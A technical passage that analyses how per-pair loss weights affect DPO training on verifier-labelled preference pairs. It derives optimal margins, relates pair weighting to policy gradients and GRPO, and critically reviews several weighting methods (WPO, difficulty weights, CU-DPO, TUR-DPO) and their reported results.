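Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as a standard way to limit overfitting. The best theoretical support comes from *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025), which studies models with more parameters than data points. If gradient descent runs forever, the parameters grow without limit and the predicted probabilities become badly overconfident. If it stops at the right time, the predictions are well calibrated, and the result is close to that of explicitly penalising large parameters. But their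 labels are noisy, so each example has a true probability strictly between 0 and 1 for the model to recover. A deterministic verifier supplies no such probability, and their theorem doesn't establish when DPO on verifier labels should stop.

Early stopping also treats pairs unequally, so two pairs with identical labels can finish a run with very different margins. IPO aims for the same margin on every pair, but under early stopping each pair's margin is whatever it has reached when training stops. That depends on how strongly the policy's parameters affect the difference between the pair's two responses, how many other pairs push in the same direction, the learning rate, and $\beta$.

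## What does a weight on a pair change in the learned policy?

A pair weight is a non-negative number $w$ that multiplies one pair's loss, so weighted DPO minimises the average of $-w\log\sigma(m)$. Doubling the weight doubles the pair's gradient at any given margin $m$. Whether the trained policy then separates the two responses more strongly depends on the labels, on how long training runs, and on how the other pairs affect the same parameters.

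### When the labels disagree

Suppose the policy can set the probability of every response freely, and take two responses $a$ and $b$ to one prompt. Over many comparisons, $a$ wins a share $q$ of the time. Let $m$ be the implicit reward of $a$ minus that of $b$, whichever of them wins. A comparison that $a$ wins has weight $w_a$, and one that $b$ wins has weight $w_b$. The expected loss is

$$L(m)=-q\,w_a\log\sigma(m)-(1-q)\,w_b\log\sigma(-m),$$

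and its derivative is

$$L'(m)=-q\,w_a\,\sigma(-m)+(1-q)\,w_b\,\sigma(m).$$

Setting this to zero and using $\sigma(m)/\sigma(-m)=e^m$ gives

$$m=\log\frac{q}{1-q}+\log\frac{w_a}{w_b}.$$

The second derivative is positive everywhere, so this is the only minimum. With $q=0.8$ and equal weights, the margin is ln 4, or about 1.39. Doubling $w_a$ raises it to ln 8, or about 2.08, which is the margin that equal weights would give if $a$ won eight comparisons in nine. Weighting one outcome more than the other therefore has the same effect as changing the labels. At $\beta=0.1$, doubling $w_a$ means the ratio of the two responses' probabilities changes by a factor of about a billion instead of a million.

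Most weights, such as those based on the difficulty of the prompt or the length of the two responses, do not depend on which response won. For these weights, $w_a=w_b$, so the second logarithm is zero and the optimum for this pair does not change.

If the preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model, positive weights do not move the optimum, however many pairs there are. Under that model, each response has a reward, and the best margin for a pair is the difference between its two rewards. An unconstrained policy can reach all of these margins at once, which minimises every pair's loss whatever its weight.

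If the preferences don't fit Bradley–Terry, no policy can match the preference rates of all the pairs. Suppose $a$ beats $b$, $b$ beats $c$ and $c$ beats $a$, each 80% of the time. The three margins must sum to zero, so the policy cannot fit all three pairs. With equal weights, the optimal policy predicts 50% for each. If the first pair has three times the weight of the others, the optimal policy predicts about 67% for that pair and 41% for each of the other two. A weight that doesn't depend on the label therefore does change the optimal policy in this case. An outcome verifier cannot produce a cycle like this because it only sorts responses into accepted and rejected, but a model judge that compares two responses at a time can.

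### When the same response always wins

With a deterministic verifier, $q=1$ and the ideal margin is infinite. A positive weight only rescales the slope of the loss, leaving it negative at every finite margin, so two runs with different weights have the same infinite target. Any difference between the trained policies has to come from how training approaches that target.

Most simply, a weight changes how fast the policy learns a pair. A single pair needs time proportional to $e^m+m-1$ to reach a margin of $m$, and a weight of $w$ divides that time by $w$. If training stops at a set time, doubling the weight raises a margin of 0.6 to 1.03, 3 to 3.72, and 6 to 6.70. Doubling the weight almost doubles the margin early in training, but later it adds only about ln 2, or 0.69.

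Weights can also change the learned policy when pairs share parameters. Suppose one parameter $\theta$ controls two margins in opposite directions, so that $m_1=\theta$ and $m_2=-\theta$. The weighted loss is lowest at $\theta=\log(w_1/w_2)$. The formula is the same for a single pair with mixed labels, because in both cases reducing one loss term increases the other. If a model has too few parameters to satisfy both pairs, their weights determine which one it fits better, however long it trains.

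Suppose we add a second parameter $\phi$ that raises both margins, so that $m_1=\phi+\theta$ and $m_2=\phi-\theta$. Training can then reduce both losses towards zero by increasing $\phi$ without limit, while $\theta$ settles near $\tfrac12\log(w_1/w_2)$. The margins then differ by about $\log(w_1/w_2)$ while both grow, so their ratio tends to 1 whatever the weights are. A large language model fine-tuned on a few thousand prompts probably resembles this case more than the first, although training may take a long time to find the equivalent of $\phi$.

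Prompts also share a limited number of training steps. A weight that depends only on the prompt cannot change the ideal response to any prompt, but it affects which prompts the policy has improved on most when training stops.

### Do weights fade in real networks?

Work on classifiers gives the best evidence about how weights behave in networks that can fit all their training labels. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a convolutional network to tell 5,000 photographs of cats from 5,000 of dogs. They weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other and trained for 1,000 passes through the data. Early on, the weights strongly affected the share of test images that the network labelled as dogs. By the end, that share no longer had any clear relation to the weights. On average, 82% of 17 differently weighted models agreed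 on the label of a test image, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random seed. (The first figure uses majority votes over nine seeds, which removes some of the randomness, so the two are not strictly comparable.)

The effect of the weights also faded when Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases. With the most extreme weights, however, the model's predictions took more than 100 passes through the training data to settle, compared with the three or four passes usual for fine-tuning BERT. An L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, preserved some of the effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small replication, found the same difference between L2 and dropout on image data.

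Giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times. On data that a linear model can separate, gradient descent converges to the direction that makes the smallest margin as large as possible, as in the linear approximation to DPO. Copying an example does not change that direction, so the effect of the weight fades. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, trace the problem to the shape of the loss. For a large margin $m$, the logistic loss is close to $e^{-m}$, and $w\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\log w)}$, so a weight only shifts the margin by a constant.

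They propose a loss whose tail decays more slowly, at a polynomial rate such as $1/m$. For a single pair with a fixed gradient direction, the margin under that loss eventually grows as the cube root of $w$ times the training time. Doubling the weight leaves the margin about 26% larger, however long training runs. On photographs with unbalanced classes, their loss beat weighted cross-entropy by up to 9 percentage points. So weights can keep their effect in a large network if the loss has a polynomial tail.

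DPO on verifier labels meets both conditions for the effect of weights to fade, since it uses the logistic loss and its labels never contradict one another. But it usually runs for far fewer passes than the networks in which weights stopped mattering. Byrd and Lipton found that the predictions of differently weighted models began to converge only long after the models had fitted every training label. Iterative training also replaces the pairs every round, which leaves even less time for the effect to fade. A typical DPO run therefore probably ends while the weights still matter.

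A constant shift in the margin also affects a classifier and a policy differently. A classifier's decision depends only on the sign of its output, so shifting a large margin doesn't change the decision. A policy draws samples, and at $\beta=0.1$ a shift of ln 2 multiplies the ratio of two responses' probabilities by $2^{10}$, or about 1,000. That can matter if the rejected response is still common. If the margin is already 6, the ratio has changed by a factor of $e^{60}$ relative to the reference, and another factor of 1,000 will rarely show up in samples.

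Removing examples had a lasting effect, but weighting them did not. When Byrd and Lipton trained on fewer images of one class, the network assigned more test images to the other class, and reweighting the loss failed to correct this. Similarly, the limiting solution for separable data must order a pair correctly even if its weight is 0.01, but not if its weight is zero. If training runs for long enough, the effect of filtering out a pair can therefore differ from that of giving it a very small weight.

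### Weights compared with other changes to the loss

Several other changes to a pair's loss are meant to emphasise some pairs more than others. They are easy to confuse with weights because some have almost the same effect at the first step. Let $h=m/\beta$ be the change in the log-ratio between the chosen and rejected responses since the start of training.

- A pair weight multiplies the loss, so the gradient factor is $w\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$.
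- A per-pair beta replaces $\beta$ with $\beta_i$ inside the sigmoid, so the factor is $\beta_i\,\sigma(-\beta_i h)$.
- A margin offset $\delta$ replaces $m$ with $m-\delta$, so the factor is $\beta\,\sigma(\delta-\beta h)$.
- A soft label treats the chosen response as the winner with probability $s$, so the factor is $\beta\,[s-\sigma(\beta h)]$.
- A regression target $t$, as in IPO, replaces the logistic loss with $(m-t)^2$, so the factor is $2\beta\,(t-\beta h)$.

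The table gives these factors in thousandths for $\beta=0.1$. The middle column is for the pair worked through earlier, whose margin had reached 0.6. A negative factor means training narrows the gap between the responses.

| Change to the loss | h = 0 | h = 6 | h = 30 | Optimal margin when one response always wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 35 | 4.7 | infinite |
| Weight of 2 | 100 | 71 | 9.5 | infinite |
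| Beta of 0.2 for this pair | 100 | 46 | 0.5 | infinite |
| Offset of ln 2 | 67 | 52 | 9.1 | infinite |
| Soft label of 0.8 | 30 | 15 | −15 | 1.39 |
| Regression target of ½ | 100 | −20 | −500 | 0.5 |

Doubling a pair's weight and doubling its beta have the same effect at the first step. By $h=30$, the pair with doubled weight still has twice the ordinary gradient, while the pair with doubled beta has about a tenth of the ordinary gradient. A larger beta therefore makes the pair move quickly at first and then almost stop. The two changes also affect the direction of training differently in the long run. Wang and colleagues note that multiplying a classifier's outputs by a constant for each class changes the limiting solution, while weighting its loss does not. In the limit, DPO makes the smallest value of $\beta_i h$ as large as possible. If two pairs both have this smallest value, the one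 with twice the beta has half the change in log-ratio. Raising a pair's beta to emphasise it can therefore have the opposite effect if training runs for long.

An offset of $\delta$ starts out weaker than a weight of $e^\delta$ but approaches it as the margin $m$ grows, because $\sigma(\delta-m)$ is close to $e^{\delta}\sigma(-m)$ when $m$ is large. The offset's effect then fades in the same way as the weight's.

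Soft labels and regression targets make the optimal margin finite. Conservative DPO applies one soft label $s$ to every pair. *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes this as shrinking the whole objective uniformly. That is accurate at the first step, where the soft label multiplies the usual gradient by $2s-1$, but not later. Once the margin passes 1.39 in the example, the soft label reverses the gradient, which no positive weight can do. The regression target also reverses the gradient, and the reversed gradient grows as the margin overshoots further. Pair weights affect the optimum only if the policy cannot reach every target, in which case they determine which pairs miss their targets by the most.

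Weights can imitate a soft label if the loss includes each pair in both orders. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, do this for route-planning and packing problems, where a program can compute the exact value of every solution. The wrong order has a weight of 1, and the right order has a weight of $1+\lambda\Delta/\bar\Delta$. Here $\Delta$ is the difference in reward between the two solutions, $\bar\Delta$ is its average over the batch and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the weighting. By the formula for mixed labels with $q=\tfrac12$, the optimal margin is

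$$m=\log\left(1+\lambda\,\frac{\Delta}{\bar\Delta}\right).$$

With $\lambda=1$, an average difference in reward gives a target margin of ln 2, and a difference three times as large gives ln 4. The method's loss has no reference policy, so the margin is a multiple of the difference in log-probability. With a pass-or-fail verifier and only accepted–rejected pairs, every difference in reward equals the average, so every pair has the same target margin, ln(1 + λ). The method then reduces to one soft label for the whole dataset.

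### Choosing the pairs is already a form of weighting

The number of pairs per prompt implicitly weights the prompt. Its effect is clearest in a comparison with the gradient of the solve rate, the objective that reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward is meant to increase.

The score of a response is the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the model's parameters. Let $s^+$ be the average score of the policy's correct responses to a prompt, and $s^-$ that of its incorrect ones. The solve rate $p$ is the total probability of the correct responses. Since $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, its gradient is

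$$\nabla p=\sum_{y\ \text{correct}}\pi(y\mid x)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)=p\,s^+.$$

The probabilities of all responses always sum to one, so the average score over all responses is zero:

$$p\,s^+ +(1-p)\,s^-=0.$$

Multiplying this by $p$ and subtracting it from the previous line gives

$$\nabla p=p\,s^+-p\,\big[p\,s^++(1-p)\,s^-\big]=p(1-p)\,(s^+-s^-).$$

DPO's first step has a similar form. All margins start at zero, so each pair contributes $\tfrac{\beta}{2}$ times the score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. If $k$ of $n$ sampled responses pass and the developer uses every possible pair, the total for the prompt is

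$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,k(n-k)\,\big(\bar s^+-\bar s^-\big),$$

where the bars denote averages over the sampled responses. If the responses come from the current policy, the expected value of this is exactly $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\,n(n-1)\,\nabla p$. The gradient of the KL penalty is also zero at the start, when the policy equals the reference. The first step of DPO on all pairs is therefore, on average, an ordinary policy-gradient step.

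The factor $k(n-k)$ disappears if the developer uses a fixed number of pairs per prompt, or uses all the pairs but averages the loss within each prompt.

GRPO's weighting lies between that of using all pairs and that of using a fixed number, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for pass-or-fail rewards. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis, 2026) shows that this division leaves a factor of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ in front of the difference between the mean scores. The variant Dr. GRPO omits the division and keeps the factor $p(1-p)$.

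| Accepted out of 8 | Number of possible pairs | Influence with all pairs | Influence in GRPO | Influence with a fixed number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 7 | 7 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 1 |
| 2 or 6 | 12 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 1 |
| 3 or 5 | 15 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

(Influence is the factor in front of the difference between the mean scores, relative to a prompt with four accepted responses.)

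Each choice corresponds to a different objective. Using all pairs follows the gradient of the average solve rate, and GRPO follows the gradient of the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, as Heckel and colleagues report from earlier work. With a fixed number of pairs, the factor $p(1-p)$ disappears, and the corresponding objective is the average log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The match is imperfect for very hard and very easy prompts because they often yield no pairs. With eight samples and a solve rate of 0.05, the missing pairs reduce the prompt's average influence to about a third of its nominal value.

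Heckel and colleagues tested how much such choices matter in reinforcement learning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on arithmetic puzzles, which it initially solved 2.5% of the time. The ordinary policy gradient, GRPO and a version that gives every prompt equal influence all levelled off at about 74%. Three weightings that favoured hard prompts over easy ones reached about 80%. However, Heckel and colleagues show repeated runs for only one of these three, and all three also penalise the responses to a prompt when all of them fail, which pairs cannot do. The advantage was similar for a second base model, trained on GSM8K. But they found no notable difference between the weightings when they started from fine-tuned models that already solved 30–40% of their problems. The differences in the table may therefore matter little in practice, at least for models that are already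 competent.

### From pair weights to policy gradients

DPO matches the policy gradient only at the first step. After that, the factor $\sigma(-m)$ in each pair's gradient varies from pair to pair, and the sampled responses no longer come from the current policy.

Zhang and colleagues extend the link to rewards that are not just 0 or 1. They draw two responses independently from the policy, with rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$ and scores $s_1$ and $s_2$, and prove that

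$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[r]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r_1-r_2)(s_1-s_2)\big].$$

The proof is to multiply out the product. The terms $r_1s_2$ and $r_2s_1$ average to zero because the draws are independent and the mean score is zero. Each of the other two terms averages to $\nabla\mathbb{E}[r]$. The policy gradient is therefore a sum over pairs, each weighted by its difference in reward. With rewards of 0 and 1, this reduces to the formula for $\nabla p$.

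DPO's own factor works differently, because it doesn't depend on how much better one solution is than the other. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with two pairs. In the first, the better solution is worth 10 units more and the policy gives the two about equal probability, so the factor is 0.50. In the second, the solutions differ by only 0.01 units but the policy gives the worse one much higher probability, so the factor is 0.92. Unweighted preference training therefore scales the second pair's gradient by almost twice as much, even though its solutions are almost equally good. They use this to motivate weighting by the difference in reward, and prove that the gap between the two gradients is at most a constant times the average mismatch between their coefficients.

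This is weaker support for weighting than it may appear. The result requires pairs drawn from the current policy, and Zhang and colleagues state that it doesn't establish convergence or higher expected reward. It also leaves out the reversed pairs and the adjustment for solution length used in the method they tested. The bound compares the raw size of the coefficients, so multiplying the whole loss by a constant changes the bound but not the direction of training.

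Their experiments have similar limits. When trained on route planning with 100 locations and tested on 500, the weighted method finished 7.7% below a strong conventional solver, while unweighted preference training finished 56% below it. But the weighted method also included the reversed pairs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the weights. The models were small networks that construct routes, not language models.

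For a pass-or-fail verifier, the lemma gives no reason to weight one accepted–rejected pair above another. All these pairs have a reward difference of 1. Differences in reward become informative only when the verifier returns a graded score, such as the share of unit tests passed or a process verifier's estimate. Even then, the weight would also have to cancel DPO's own factor to reproduce the policy gradient exactly, which requires

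$$w=\frac{r^+-r^-}{\beta\,\sigma(-m)},$$

where $r^+$ and $r^-$ are the rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. This weight grows with the margin. At a margin of 3 it is about ten times its value at the start, so it is largest for the pairs that the policy already orders correctly. On fresh samples this is harmless because rejected responses become rare as the policy improves. On a fixed set of pairs with 0/1 rewards, the same weight turns DPO into unlikelihood training, the baseline that Rafailov and colleagues found to produce meaningless text.

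Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CoVerRL*, derive a related link for a model that learns to judge solutions, trained with GRPO on equal numbers of judgements about a presumed correct solution and a presumed wrong one. They find that the combined gradient is roughly $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ times a DPO-style difference, where $p$ is now the rate of correct judgements. The derivation assumes that the model judges both kinds of solution equally well. It also treats the gradients of the log-probabilities of "correct" and "wrong" as equal and opposite, which is exact only when the two verdicts are equally likely. The GRPO and DPO forms agree in direction but change differently during training, because GRPO's factor depends on the success rate and DPO's on the margin relative to the reference. The paper nonetheless calls them mathematically equivalent.

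### Keeping weights on a common scale

Multiplying every weight by 2 has the same effect as doubling the learning rate in plain gradient descent. A weighted run can therefore beat an unweighted one simply because its steps are larger. The usual safeguard is to divide each weight by the average weight, so that the new average is 1. The ordered-pair version of the method by Zhang and colleagues doesn't do this, and its weights average $1+\lambda$, or 2 when $\lambda=1$. Adaptive optimisers such as AdamW largely cancel a constant factor, but not changes in the average weight between batches.

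The effect of a weight also depends on which pairs the average covers. If the developer normalises over the whole dataset, a batch of highly weighted pairs produces a larger step than a batch of lightly weighted ones. Normalising within each batch removes that difference but makes a pair's final weight depend on which other pairs are in the batch. Normalising within each prompt removes weighting between prompts and leaves only the weighting among each prompt's pairs.

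Zhu and colleagues, who weight individual tokens, have another reason to require the weights to average 1. They choose weights that minimise a bound on the error from wrong labels. Without the constraint, setting every weight to zero would make part of that bound vanish. They also treat the weights as constants when they compute the gradient, which matters whenever a weight depends on the current policy. If the gradient passed through the weight, training could reduce the loss on a badly ordered pair by lowering its weight instead of correcting the order.

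Some formulas produce extreme weights. For example, $1/(p(1-p))$, where $p$ is the solve rate, is 4 when half the responses pass but about 33 when only one of 32 passes. Clipping caps every weight at a fixed limit. This prevents a few pairs from dominating an update, but the clipped weights no longer correspond exactly to the intended objective.

The order of clipping and normalising also matters. Four pairs with weights of 1, 1, 1 and 9 average 3, so normalising to an average of 1 gives 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 and 3. Clipping at 2 then lowers the average to 0.75. Normalising again restores the average to 1 but raises the largest weight to 2.67, above the limit.

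Unequal weights also make the gradient noisier. If the pairs' gradients are independent and equally variable, a weighted average of them is as noisy as an unweighted average of

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

pairs. This is the effective sample size. It equals $n$ when all weights are equal, and for weights of 1, 1, 1 and 9 it is only 1.7. Suppose a developer has 60,000 pairs and gives a tenth of them a weight of 5.5 and the rest 0.5. The average weight is 1, but the effective sample size is about 18,500. The emphasis on the selected pairs has to be worth the loss of more than two-thirds of the data's averaging power.

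Even that figure is too high for verifier-derived pairs. The 16 pairs built from four accepted and four rejected responses reuse the same eight responses, so their gradients are far from independent. DPO also multiplies each weight $w$ by $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the pair's margin. A pair with a weight of 2 and a margin of 3 therefore has less than a fifth of the gradient factor of a pair with a weight of 1 and a margin of zero. To see which pairs are contributing most to training at a given moment, a developer would need to compute the effective sample size from $w\,\sigma(-m)$ rather than from $w$ alone.

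## Which weighting schemes exist, and what is each meant to fix?

Designers of weighting schemes disagree about what is wrong with treating all pairs equally. Some schemes correct for responses written by other models, while others favour hard problems, use graded scores, discount doubtful labels, or emphasise parts of a response. Several methods described as weighting don't multiply a pair's loss, so where each weight appears in the loss matters.

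### Responses that the policy would not write

DPO treats a pair the same way however likely the current policy is to write the two responses. Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) argue that pairs far from the policy's own output teach it less. Their method, Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO), tries to imitate on-policy training with a fixed dataset. If we drew pairs of responses from the current policy and kept only those that the dataset has labelled, each pair would turn up in proportion to $\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)$, so this product is the natural weight.

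The raw product of the token probabilities is unusable because it is tiny for whole responses and varies enormously between them. If two responses each have 100 tokens, with a probability of 0.9 per token in one and 0.8 in the other, the policy is about 130,000 times as likely to write the first. WPO instead uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which gives 0.9 and 0.8. This makes training stable but removes almost all of the difference the derivation requires, so WPO only loosely approximates on-policy sampling.

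A further correction deals with uncertain contexts. When many next tokens are reasonable, even the policy's own samples have low token probabilities. WPO therefore divides each token's probability by the average probability of a token sampled at that point:

$$v(y)=\exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)}{\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid y_{<t},x)^2}\right),\qquad w=v(y^+)\,v(y^-).$$

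If the policy splits its probability evenly between four tokens, each token's probability and the average are both 0.25, so the ratio is 1. The policy's own samples then have weights near 1, and text that is unlikely under the policy has a lower weight. WPO recomputes the weights during training but treats them as constants in the gradient.

Zhou and colleagues trained two models, Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B, on about 63,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general instruction-following dataset whose responses came from other models. They also built a mixed dataset in which GPT-4-turbo judged, for each prompt, five responses from the model being trained and one of its own. Their main measure was AlpacaEval 2, which uses an automatic judge to compare a model's responses with GPT-4-turbo's and corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. Before this training, Mistral scored 9.5% and Llama-3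 scored 26.0%. An appendix gives scores on GSM8K.

| Model and training data | AlpacaEval, DPO | AlpacaEval, WPO | GSM8K before training | GSM8K, DPO | GSM8K, WPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, other models' responses | 20.6 | 24.4 | 38.9 | 30.2 | 32.6 |
| Mistral, mixed | 37.9 | 42.0 | 38.9 | 32.2 | 30.7 |
| Llama-3, other models' responses | 28.2 | 33.8 | 75.8 | 74.7 | 72.0 |
| Llama-3, mixed | 44.2 | 45.8 | 75.8 | 75.1 | 66.7 |

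WPO beat DPO on instruction following in all four settings, averaged over five random seeds. On GSM8K, it scored below the starting model in all four settings and below DPO in three, once by more than 8 points. Zhou and colleagues attribute the losses to the "alignment tax", the tendency of preference training to damage other abilities. The GSM8K scores measure a side effect of training on general instructions, so they don't show how WPO would perform with pairs built by an answer checker, but they are no reason to expect its gains to carry over to mathematics.

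Weighting by the likelihood of the rejected response alone worked about as well as full WPO. Weighting by the likelihood of the chosen response alone was worse than WPO throughout and usually worse than plain DPO. WPO therefore seems to help by lowering the probability of bad responses that the policy is likely to write, and much less by accounting for the likelihood of good ones.

The standard recipe for verifier-derived pairs uses the model's own samples, so nearly all the WPO weights would be close to 1 at the start of each round, and the method would have little to correct. The exceptions are pairs that include text from elsewhere, such as the human-written solutions that Pang and colleagues added to the accepted set. The weights would also differ more as the policy moved away from the model that produced the samples.

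Smaller training steps may also explain some of WPO's results. Zhou and colleagues normalise the weights for unpaired data but not for pairs, so weights below 1 shrink the loss on pairs, and they used the same learning rate for WPO and DPO in the Mistral runs. When they extended training to five passes through the data, DPO's scores dropped sharply after the second pass while WPO's held steady. Giving every pair the same weight below 1 could produce some of that stability, although an adaptive optimiser would reduce the effect.

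### Hard problems

Ma, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Plug-and-Play Training Framework for Preference Optimization*, start from a different complaint, which is that DPO spends as much effort on problems a model has mastered as on those it keeps getting wrong. They sample $N$ responses to each problem and count the correct ones, $c$, and the wrong ones, $e$. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the weight is

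$$w=\begin{cases}1+\alpha\,\dfrac{e}{N} & \text{if } c=0,\\[2ex] 1+\alpha\,\dfrac{e}{c\,N} & \text{if } c>0.\end{cases}$$

With the paper's settings, $N=16$ and $\alpha=1$, the weight is 2 for a problem the model never solves, 1.94 for one it solves once, 1.44 for twice, 1.19 for four times and 1.06 for eight. The scheme therefore gives noticeably more weight to problems with at most two or three correct samples and weights the rest almost equally. The weight depends on the number of samples as well as the solve rate. At a solve rate of 25%, it is 1.19 with 16 samples and 1.05 with 64.

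For each problem, the chosen response is one of the model's correct solutions, or the dataset's solution if the model has none. The rejected response gives the most frequent wrong answer. Because each problem has one pair, a hard problem already has more influence than it would in an ordinary policy gradient, and the weight increases that influence further.

Ma and colleagues call $w$ a weight, but their loss is $-\log\sigma(w\,m)$, with $w$ inside the sigmoid. For DPO, this is a separate beta for each pair, so the extra emphasis wears off as the margin grows. With $w=2$, it is gone once the pair's ordinary margin reaches

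$$\ln(1+\sqrt2)\approx 0.88.$$

Their runs made at most one pass through the data and updated only a small set of added parameters, so many pairs probably stayed in the range where the larger beta helps. In IPO, multiplying beta by $w$ would divide the target change in the log-ratio by $w$, so the target for the hardest problems would be half that for the easiest ones.

The experiments used 20,000 problems derived from MATH to train three models with DPO and three related losses, including IPO. The table shows DPO's scores on MATH-500.

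| Model | Before training | DPO | DPO with difficulty weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 22.8 | 24.8 | 25.6 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 51.0 | 55.8 | 57.6 |
| GLM4-9B-Chat | 45.2 | 46.2 | 47.2 |

The DPO improvements amount to four, nine and five extra problems out of 500. Across all twelve combinations of model and loss, the weights raised the MATH-500 score in eight, left it unchanged in two and lowered it in two, for an average gain of 0.6 points. On GSM8K, which these models had not trained on, five combinations improved, five got worse and two stayed the same. In a separate experiment, Ma and colleagues trained ChatGLM3-6B on 20,000 problems derived from GSM8K, and the weights raised DPO's score from 59.96% to 60.34% but lowered IPO's from 55.34% to 54.28%.

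Each setting has one reported score, and the standard error of a score near 56% on 500 problems is about 2.2 points. The MATH-500 results are in an encouraging direction, but the effect is small enough that a different random seed might change much of the pattern.

A more specific weakness of the scheme is that it gives the most weight to problems without a correct sample, which are exactly those where the chosen response comes from the dataset. In a separate comparison, Ma and colleagues found that dataset solutions worked much worse as chosen responses than the model's own solutions. They suggest that the model learns to copy the dataset's style instead of its reasoning. They describe this as a problem for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which often fails to produce any correct solution and writes very differently from the dataset. Capping the weight on these pairs, or leaving them out, would test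 whether the difficulty weight works better without them.

### Graded quality

*Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (CU-DPO; Mohsin, Umer and Fox, 2026) replaces the pass-or-fail verdict with a score $U$ between 0 and 1, to keep the differences in quality that the verdict hides. A judge model, Qwen 2.5 7B, rates correctness, efficiency and coherence, and sets how much each counts. Sound reasoning with a minor slip might score about 0.5 and a fundamentally flawed solution about 0.2. Across 3,600 solutions, the score correlated at 0.85 with independent measures of quality.

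The paper describes the training as utility-weighted, but it uses the ordinary DPO loss and doesn't weight the pairs. The scores affect only which pairs enter the training set and which response in each pair is labelled as chosen. Two pairs with the same implicit reward margin therefore have the same loss, even if one has scores of 0.9 and 0.2 and the other has scores of 0.60 and 0.55.

Mohsin and colleagues also claim that at the optimum the margin equals the difference in score, $\Delta U$. This would hold if the better response won only a share $\sigma(\Delta U)$ of the comparisons, or equivalently if the loss used soft labels:

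$$-\sigma(\Delta U)\log\sigma(m)-\sigma(-\Delta U)\log\sigma(-m).$$

With a score difference of 0.7, the better response would win 67% of the time. In the pairs they construct, the higher-scoring response always wins, so the ideal margin is infinite, as it is with any deterministic verifier. They find that the learned implicit reward is close to linear in the score, with an $R^2$ of 0.97. However, stopping training early could also produce this pattern, and a linear relation doesn't show that the margin equals $\Delta U$.

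The method trains in two phases on 450 problems. For each problem, the model writes one solution with each of eight prompts, which suggest strategies such as working backwards or checking the result. The first phase pairs the highest-scoring solution with each of the other seven. For the second phase, the model tries to repair solutions that scored below 0.4, and training then compares better and worse attempts that use the same strategy.

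The main text describes the second phase this way, but the dataset statistics don't match. In those statistics, 74% of the second-phase pairs compare two original solutions. Each problem has only one original solution per strategy, so these pairs must compare different strategies.

| Model | Method | DeepMath | HARDMath2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | Before training | 64.2 | 42.1 |
| | Binary DPO | 65.3 | 43.2 |
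| | CU-DPO | 69.8 | 48.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | Before training | 61.5 | 39.4 |
| | Binary DPO | 62.7 | 40.6 |
| | CU-DPO | 67.2 | 45.9 |

CU-DPO beat DPO with binary labels by about 5 points on both sets of mathematics problems and by about 3 points on the programming benchmark HumanEval. On DeepMath, the first phase alone raised DeepSeek-R1 8B's score from 64.2% to 66.1%, so most of the model's gain came from the second phase.

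The paper reports p-values below 0.0001 for the mathematics results, based on three seeds per method. With three seeds, even a t-statistic of 18, among the largest it lists, corresponds to a two-sided p-value of about 0.003. Each test set also has only 150 problems, so a score of 67% has a standard error of nearly 4 points. The gains are consistent across seven models, but they are less certain than the reported p-values imply.

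Comparing CU-DPO with the binary baseline also can't isolate the effect of graded scores, because CU-DPO adds repaired solutions, chooses pairs differently and has a second training phase. A direct test would compare ordinary DPO, DPO with a weight that grows with $\Delta U$, and DPO with the soft labels above, all trained on CU-DPO's pairs.

### Uncertain comparisons

Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues (2026), in *TUR-DPO*, reduce the weight of pairs whose reasoning looks unreliable. For each response, a model extracts a small graph, typically of three to six statements with links showing which statement supports which. The method extracts the graph three times with slightly different prompts or sampling settings, and measures how much the results vary. It then adds the average uncertainty of a verifier about whether each statement is correct. If $\bar u$ is the average total for the two responses,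 the weight is

$$w=\frac{1.2}{1+\bar u},\quad\text{limited to the range from 0.05 to 1.}$$

A pair keeps its full weight up to $\bar u=0.2$, and the weight falls to 0.6 at $\bar u=1$. The lower limit on the weight would take effect only at $\bar u=23$, so in practice the scheme reduces the weight of doubtful pairs without coming close to removing them.

TUR-DPO also scores each response with a shaped reward $r$, which combines factual and task accuracy with the structure of the graph and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. Circular arguments and unsupported statements lower the structural score. The complete loss is

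$$-w\log\sigma\big(m+\gamma\,\Delta r\big),$$

where $\Delta r$ is the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's. This combines a true pair weight with a margin offset.

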